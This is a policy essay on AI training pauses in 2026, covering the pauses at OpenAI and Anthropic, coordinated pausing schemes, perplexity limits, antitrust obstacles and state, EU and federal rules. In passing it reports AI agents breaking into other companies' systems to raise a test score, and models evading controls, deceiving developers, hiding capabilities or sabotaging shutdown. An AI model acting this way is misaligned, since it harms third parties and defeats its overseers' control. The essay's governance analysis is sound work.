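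Model releases don't show an obvious loss either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after the first pause, and it set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beat it by five points on November 9, but OpenAI roughly caught up later that month. If the two pauses had badly damaged OpenAI, it probably would not have caught up so quickly.

But the index is too coarse to measure the effect of such short pauses. On its cybersecurity version, the frontier rose by about 11 points in six or seven months, or about 1.7 points a month. At that rate, two weeks without any progress would set a developer back by less than one point, and both of OpenAI's pauses together would set it back by about 1.4 points. OpenAI continued much of its research, so the real loss was probably smaller. Differences of that size are hard to separate from the other reasons one model scores higher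 than another.

The scores may also have come too early to show how much the pause set OpenAI back. Altman expected the first pause to delay later models rather than the ones OpenAI was about to release. If he was right, Astra's score is little evidence of the setback, and some of the delayed models may not have appeared by November. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic could also hide the setback, because Anthropic had slowed down too, and the two could have stayed level while both fell behind where they would otherwise have been.

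Revenue is similarly incomplete evidence. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) cites Time figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in late August, against OpenAI's $40 billion. Anthropic had this lead even though it had kept Mythos from the public for two months and lost its two best models for 18 days. Altman attributed OpenAI's position to mistakes in product direction and pretraining, not to safety pauses. Anthropic's lead owed a lot to its popular coding tool, Claude Code, and might have been larger without the interruptions.

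The 18-day order could not have cost Anthropic much of a year's revenue unless customers stayed away afterward. If it had lost a fifth of its revenue while Fable and Mythos were unavailable, the loss would have been about 1% of the year's total. The larger danger was that businesses would stop trusting a supplier whose models could suddenly become unavailable, or that investors would doubt its future. Kahn raised the concern about investors, noting that Anthropic had confidentially filed to list its shares earlier that month and that a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. The revenue figures suggest that customers did not leave in large numbers, though a company growing this fast could lose many of them and still report higher sales.

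OpenAI's pauses put even less revenue at risk, because customers could keep using every model they were already paying for. Business customers supplied more than half of its revenue by August, and most of them probably never noticed that training had stopped. A long pause would put more revenue at risk, because OpenAI would eventually have nothing new to sell while its rivals did.

### Why the companies may have stopped

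Pausing may have been in OpenAI's own interest. Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said OpenAI was "pursuing its self interest", since nobody wants to train models that break out of their environments, sabotage their own usefulness and create legal liability. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI more credit than that, but he thinks its models were misaligned and its oversight so poor that it had little choice but to pause. He also thinks a sceptic could reasonably expect the slowdown to amount to nothing, or mostly to what OpenAI would have had to do anyway. Juno's second decision to stop its cancer trial was similar, because the product it gave up was already failing.

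The chemical industry's record suggests that this kind of self-interest is enough when the harm would cost the company money. Accidents are expensive for chemical companies, and members of Responsible Care reduced theirs, but they did not cut pollution faster than other companies. An agent that hacks another company is like an accident, because the developer may face lawsuits and lose its customers' trust. A model that helps a stranger plan an attack months after its release may cost the developer much less. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is the better evidence that a developer will also act on that second kind of danger, although Anthropic may also have gained from the publicity and its reputation for caution.

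Political pressure is another possible explanation. TechSpot asked how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders, dated August 10, had influenced OpenAI. The threat can't have caused the two-week pause, which had started by August 4, but it might have affected how OpenAI described the pause or how long the largest run stayed on hold. There was less pressure from the White House in September. During the week of the second pause, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and he wanted to keep that lead.

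Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan describes them as competing to look more concerned about safety without slowing down so much that customers would leave. A short pause suits that purpose because it reassures investors who fear lawsuits and barely affects sales. The same investors might object to a six-month pause.

OpenAI also had to consider its staff, since its heads of safety systems and ethics and several other senior people had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused, though he also believed its effort was sincere. If he is right, a developer sometimes has a competitive reason to pause, because losing experienced researchers to a rival can delay a developer more than stopping one kind of training for two weeks.

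A gate still holds when a developer stops out of self-interest, but these motives matter for predicting whether it would stop when stopping was expensive. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that a company that slows down voluntarily worsens its position in the race, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is sincere. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, thought that if OpenAI kept slowing down while others didn't, it risked being "replaced by Anthropic". Both comments appeared in The Verge and then in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

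OpenAI has not faced that test. When it stopped training in the summer, it was about to release a record-setting model, and it paused again in the month of that release. It knew its next product was strong, so it could accept a delay to the one after. The 2026 pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop some of its training for two weeks, without an order from a regulator, and remain a leader. We can't tell from them whether it would stop for six months, or even for two weeks if it expected a rival to pull far ahead in the meantime.

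The hold on OpenAI's largest run could come closer to an answer, because it lasted longer than the two-week pause and affected a model further in the future. Reuters did not mention that run in its report on the October restart, so it is unclear when the hold ended or what evidence led OpenAI to end it. Anthropic decided in November to pause the general release of new advanced models, and that pause may also become a harder test if it lasts long enough for a rival to release something clearly better.

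## Agreements among developers to pause together

A developer that fears falling behind during a long pause could agree with its rivals that they will all stop at the same point. This would cover more developers without waiting for a law. OpenAI's leaders asked for something like it in November 2026, writing that their company's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The companies would have to agree on what triggers a pause and who decides when it ends. In the United States, they would also have to comply with antitrust law, which usually forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less.

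### How coordinated pausing would work

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett of GovAI set out a scheme for such an agreement in *Coordinated pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to develop a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to similar ones already on sale, and holds back related research papers.
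3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer of the failed model isolates it, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under a third party's supervision.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold, which could require harder and more varied tests than the ones that triggered the pause.

Under this scheme, a rival's dangerous model is a reason to stop, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies can treat it as grounds for continuing. If the scheme had been in force in April 2026, Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly could have halted OpenAI's work on similar models before OpenAI had built one as capable. But OpenAI would have had to trust its closest competitor's judgement of the danger, and somebody would have had to decide which of OpenAI's models were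 similar. Alaga and Schuett leave the definition of "similar" to later research.

Participants in these agreements are also asked not to publish the weights of frontier models, because developers could not recall them during a later pause. To join, developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai would have to change how they release their best models.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers:

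| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | A single developer can ignore it |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Developers must trust one organisation with a lot of power |
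| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | New laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pauses, but they consider a mutual auditor the most promising arrangement until then. Each company would sign a contract with the same outside organisation, which would test all their models and tell them when to pause and resume. This could break the deadlock between companies that each promise to pause only if the other does. It would also have prevented the three weeks in autumn 2026 when OpenAI had resumed training but hadn't announced it. In 2023, only METR, then called ARC Evals, seemed able to act as the auditor. It has since examined confidential evidence at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the idea is more practical now than when Alaga and Schuett proposed it.

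A company could also abuse the scheme. The leader might exaggerate a danger to stop its rivals from catching up. If different auditors tested different companies, a developer that was behind might want to trigger a pause so that it could catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest open testing methods and protection for whistleblowers, since faking a dangerous result would probably take the cooperation of several teams.

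### What companies and legislators proposed in 2026

In June, the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the essay argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Anthropic expected to do so itself if the other developers at or near the frontier did too and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would need to stop under the same conditions. The agreement would also need to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it, and who settles disputes.

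On September 3, five state legislators issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They asked the companies to negotiate the framework jointly and let third parties verify compliance, but did not propose a trigger. The legislators had led the passage of safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

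OpenAI proposed an agreement of this kind in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that passing each limit should require proof of adequate safeguards, and that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

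OpenAI's proposal only partly answers the Anthropic Institute's three questions. It specifies the measure that would trigger a pause, but not the level at which the first pause would begin. The pause would end when monitoring was good enough, but OpenAI hasn't defined what counts as good enough. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

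### Perplexity as a shared trigger

If two companies promise to stop at a "dangerous" level of capability but use different tests, each can conclude that the other reached that level first. A shared measure gives them the same stopping point. In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiment, a known threshold helped groups cooperate.

A language model gives a probability to every token, or small piece of text, that could come next. To measure its perplexity, researchers take text that the model did not see in training and look at the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. If this was always 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. When the probabilities vary, the calculation uses their logarithms:

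loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

Developers usually report the loss, which OpenAI has measured on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1. Small differences in loss can therefore correspond to very large differences in what a model can do, so it isn't obvious where to set a limit.

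Perplexity has advantages as a trigger for a pause. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, while there is still time to stop, and it is harder to argue about than a written safety case. But the figures companies now publish can't be compared with each other. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows Anthropic's loss curve using Anthropic's own data and units, so only its shape can be compared with OpenAI's. A company whose code is repetitive will get a lower loss from an equally good model.

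Models also divide text differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. If the first has an average loss of 1 per token, the second's is 1.25, because the same total is spread over fewer tokens. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens would correct for this, but both companies would still need to test on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project think a third party could fairly easily supply a shared test (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

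The lack of a common scale also affects which companies a pause holds back. If one company has a loss of 0.70 and another 0.74 on the same test, a common limit of 0.70 stops the leader and lets the follower catch up. Without a common test, each company could still promise not to improve on its own latest score, but that would keep the leader ahead and give the follower much less reason to sign.

### Kaplan's case against relying on perplexity

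Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and offered to work on shared measures, but he argued that a limit on pretraining loss would miss much of what makes models capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures he used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
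| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The first three models had almost the same loss, and reinforcement learning accounts for most of the difference between them. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise improved from 130 to 140 with hardly any change in loss.

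A company could also cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model was just as useful. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but a company might have a legitimate reason for a subtler change with the same effect.

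Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit could make AI more dangerous. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to ifeng's *Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit* (2026). OpenAI's July break-ins support his argument, because the OpenAI agents involved were trying to raise a test score.

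In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the frontier would gain ten points without the limit, models under the limit would gain about five, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 7.5. The estimate may not apply to closed models, and a limit would give companies a stronger reason to look for gains elsewhere.

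The effect of a limit also depends on when it begins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A limit at GPT-4's level would have done little to slow OpenAI in those years. But its pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit would slow OpenAI more now.

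Larsen and colleagues support a limit despite these problems, as long as a reasonable third party oversees it. They worry more about what happens when the limit ends. Researchers would keep finding better training methods during the pause, and a company that was then free to use them all at once could quickly make up the lost time. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods, though compliance would be much harder to check than a finished model's loss.

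Kaplan would also track the model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. These measures reflect the danger more directly, but a developer can measure the first two only after training the model. The third is hard to measure, since METR and Anthropic could not settle whether Anthropic's progress had doubled. I think a perplexity limit is worth having as an early warning, with Kaplan's tests used to decide whether a model may go further. A perplexity limit alone would probably push companies towards the kind of training that caused the trouble in 2026.

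### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Even a well-designed pact might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts interpret the law as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, so a plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the court won't consider whether the companies had a good reason for it. Price-fixing is the best-known example, and agreements to limit output are usually treated the same way. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition, and the companies can respond that it also helps competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved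 the same benefit.

An agreement to stop training carries the most legal risk for the companies. Felstead, an antitrust specialist at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could well treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output. He quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) for the principle that courts normally condemn such limits per se. In that case, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason instead, because college football can't exist unless the competing teams agree on some things, but it still ruled against the limit on televised games. AI developers would have a weaker argument for such an exception, because they can build models without an agreement.

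The companies might also lose under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an AI pause because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product. But an unsafe bridge can also kill people who had no part in the contract, so the companies would have to rely mainly on the scale of the danger.

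Antitrust authorities have previously acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pause would be much easier to defend morally because it would hold back a dangerous technology rather than one that reduces harm, but it is less clear that this would make it legal.

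*Sharing test results* carries less legal risk, because courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. A warning that agents have found a way out of a common test environment helps every company and has little to do with how hard they compete. Sharing the release date of an unfinished model affects competition more directly. Pachocki's figures fall between these two, and he acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Alaga and Schuett recommend sending warnings through an auditor and leaving out any plans to pause. This lowers the legal risk, but a company that hears only about the danger can't tell whether its rivals have paused.

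Parallel pauses are legal if each company decides for itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour alone is not enough. But courts also consider whether a company acted against its own interests in a way that made sense only if its rivals did the same. A very expensive pause could therefore help someone accuse a company of conspiracy, even though it could also be the best evidence that the company is sincere about safety. OpenAI could answer that it had its own reason to stop in September, because its agent had just reached the internet. According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November. If OpenAI now did the same, it would want a record of its own reasons.

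Conditional promises also carry some antitrust risk. In 2010, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused U-Haul of inviting a competitor to collude, partly through remarks its chairman made on a call with investors. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to pause if others did is similarly conditional, although it concerns safety rather than prices.

In September 2026, four consumers from Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). The complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act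 lawsuit*). The case looks weak if the companies only said they would like shared limits. Two months later, OpenAI still hadn't proposed a level for the first limit, so it is hard to see what the companies could have agreed on.

Even a weak antitrust case can discourage developers from agreeing to pause. Felstead notes that the companies could face years of litigation, triple damages, and claims from state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. He adds that a pause needs firm commitments, notices, verification and penalties to work, and that all of these help to prove an illegal agreement. He therefore concludes that, of Alaga and Schuett's four versions of a coordinated pause, voluntary pausing raises little concern and a formal agreement raises the most. He considers a mutual auditor easier to defend because each company signs its own contract with the auditor,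 but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

### Guidelines and exemptions

From 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which offered some protection to joint research if at least three other independent groups could do similar work. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026, the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked them to protect safety cooperation between AI developers.

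The old guidelines would not have helped much with a pause. They did not protect agreements that were illegal per se, and a pact that included nearly all the frontier developers would have left too few independent competitors to qualify. Felstead would like new guidelines to specify when a pause is judged under the rule of reason. That would be useful, but guidelines don't bind courts or private plaintiffs.

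The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, a federal law protects registered research ventures from triple damages and guarantees that courts will judge them under the rule of reason. It would suit a joint laboratory that studies how to monitor agents, but it generally doesn't protect limits on the members' other research, such as a pause. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer doesn't stop anyone else from suing. The state legislators' appeal doesn't protect the companies either, because a state can shield an agreement from federal antitrust law only by clearly adopting it as state policy and actively supervising it.

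AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

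### Whether a pact would protect the leaders

These critics have reason to be suspicious. If the leading developers all stopped training, they could save billions of dollars while still selling their existing models, and none would have to worry about the others releasing a better product. Customers would wait longer for improvements and might pay higher prices.

But a pact that binds only the leaders also gives everyone else time to catch up. Open-weight models are only months behind, so the leaders could lose their advantage during a year-long pause. They would benefit much more if they could also stop newcomers, for example through regulations that only a large company could afford to follow. Ferguson's suspicion of companies that ask for both a pause and barriers to newcomers is therefore more persuasive than the general charge that a pause protects incumbents. Limits based on each company's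 own latest score would also favour the leaders, because followers could never overtake them.

Antitrust law also restricts how members could respond to a rival that refused to join. Alaga and Schuett warn members not to retaliate against outsiders, because a joint boycott could break the law even if the pause itself did not. The members would have to let the outsider catch up or abandon the pause.

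A narrow exemption could reduce the danger of abuse by covering only training above an agreed threshold, forbidding any discussion of prices or existing products, and ending when an independent auditor found that the safeguards were good enough. Felstead wants such conditions, but he thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, and it could also bind a developer that would never have signed the pact.

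## A legally binding gate within one country

In early December 2026, no American law required AI developers to get government permission before training, using or releasing a new model. California required the largest developers to publish safety policies and follow them. The European Union could order a model off its market. The US government had stopped two of Anthropic's models, but only by using export controls.

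### What the state laws can stop

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says these companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and govern internal use of their models. They must also publish a report on each new model they release and tell the state about certain serious incidents. The state also receives summaries of the risks from internal use but keeps them confidential.

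SB 53 gives some legal force to a large developer's own gate by making it illegal for the developer to break its published framework. The attorney general could sue a company that had promised to stop training at some level of danger and then carried on. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which OpenAI took in every 13 minutes in August 2026. The company could also rewrite the promise first, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

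Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cover only incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. A developer's loss of control over a model is now reportable only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents didn't physically hurt anyone when they broke into other companies' systems in July, so OpenAI may not have had to report the break-ins under that category. A separate category, for models that deceive their developers to get around controls, might have applied.

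New York came closer to passing a real gate. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Hochul signed on the condition that the act be amended. The version she signed in March 2026 dropped the prohibition. Its requirements for frameworks and model reports are now identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules, so New York could tighten some requirements without another legislative vote.

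Illinois added an outside check with a law signed in July 2026, the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). But the audits don't begin until January 2028, and the auditor has no power to stop a model's development or release. A developer could train a model, release it and replace it with a better one between two audits.

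Together, the three laws cover American developers well. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate these states make up about 40% of the country's AI market. A company that sells its models nationwide has to obey all three laws, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

But legislators got this coverage by requiring little that the leading companies weren't already doing. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of unreasonably dangerous models and required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that across the states, too, the strictest bills failed and the ones that passed mostly reflect industry practice.

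### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of tasks, poses a *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

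Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, either directly or through independent experts it appoints. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can then tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

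This power lets the Commission stop a release, but the developer doesn't have to wait for approval, so the model goes on sale if officials are slow. The power is also limited to the European market, so the Commission can't end a training run in California, and it's doubtful that the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of this gap for companies that sign it. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. The code's gate therefore covers development as well as release, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to apply them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter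 on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### Voluntary tests and an improvised stop in Washington

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

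The order adds that nothing in this framework authorises a mandatory licence for new models. A developer can refuse the government access, or grant it and ignore the findings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, already had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models before release.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes this as the first direct use of American export controls on model weights. Under these controls, giving restricted technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so the letter could apply to Anthropic's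 own foreign employees.

The letter worked quickly, but it's a poor substitute for a gate. The department had published no test for Anthropic to pass, and it applied no similar controls to OpenAI. The law behind export controls also exempts such decisions from most of the court review that other agencies' decisions face. And since the controls restrict foreigners' access, they give the government no clear way to stop Americans from training a dangerous model.

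### Bills that would let an official stop a developer

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the secretary could renew the final order with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

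The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. A developer that broke an emergency order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

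The bill would give officials a power like the clinical hold, which stops a drug trial, but without the application that comes before the trial. Developers would not need approval for a new training run, so an official could act only after someone had noticed the danger. The bill would still give officials more information. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the bill's four types of reportable incident require no actual harm. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report its July break-ins as a loss of control.

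The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give similar emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Developers would have to be able to shut down their models. They would also have to report incidents such as a model concealing a capability or sabotaging a shutdown instruction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that ignoring a shutdown order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day.

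Other bills focus on release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Fines would start at $1 million a day. A bill from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for testing before public release.

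Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much power the tester should have. In June, Amodei proposed letting the government block unsafe models before deployment, requiring third-party tests, and basing penalties on revenue, according to Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*. OpenAI's proposal would also make testing compulsory, but CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI's staffing limits how strong such a gate can be.

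Congress did not act before the November elections, although LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described talks between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune on a bipartisan bill. Democrats then won both houses and will take control in January 2027. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already published a framework that includes federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him requires two-thirds of both houses. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he remained opposed to regulation. An emergency power with Republican sponsors therefore looks more likely than a licence for every frontier model.

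California may act first. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Under their recommendations, published on November 18, the state would set safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to design its successors (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*). Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

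Congress could still limit what California does. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding their own duties on frontier transparency, audits or incident reports, though it's unclear whether it would also block a shutdown power. The SAFE AI Act, which three representatives outlined in November, would instead set what its sponsor calls "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). One strong national rule would create a more uniform gate than several state rules. But a federal law that replaced California's gate with only an emergency power could leave developers with fewer points at which they have to stop.

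### What a uniform gate needs

A legally binding gate needs a rule for which developers it covers. Computing power is a convenient test because a developer knows before training begins how much it plans to use, but the test becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 10²⁵ in two years, and a developer could build it without crossing the American thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but apparently not lower them. Revenue tests can miss a well-funded laboratory that hasn't started selling anything. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

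OpenAI's agents did their damage during research and testing, so a gate at release would have come too late. A better law would require a decision on whether to proceed before the largest training runs, before a developer widely deploys a new model internally as an agent, and before release. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to require examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

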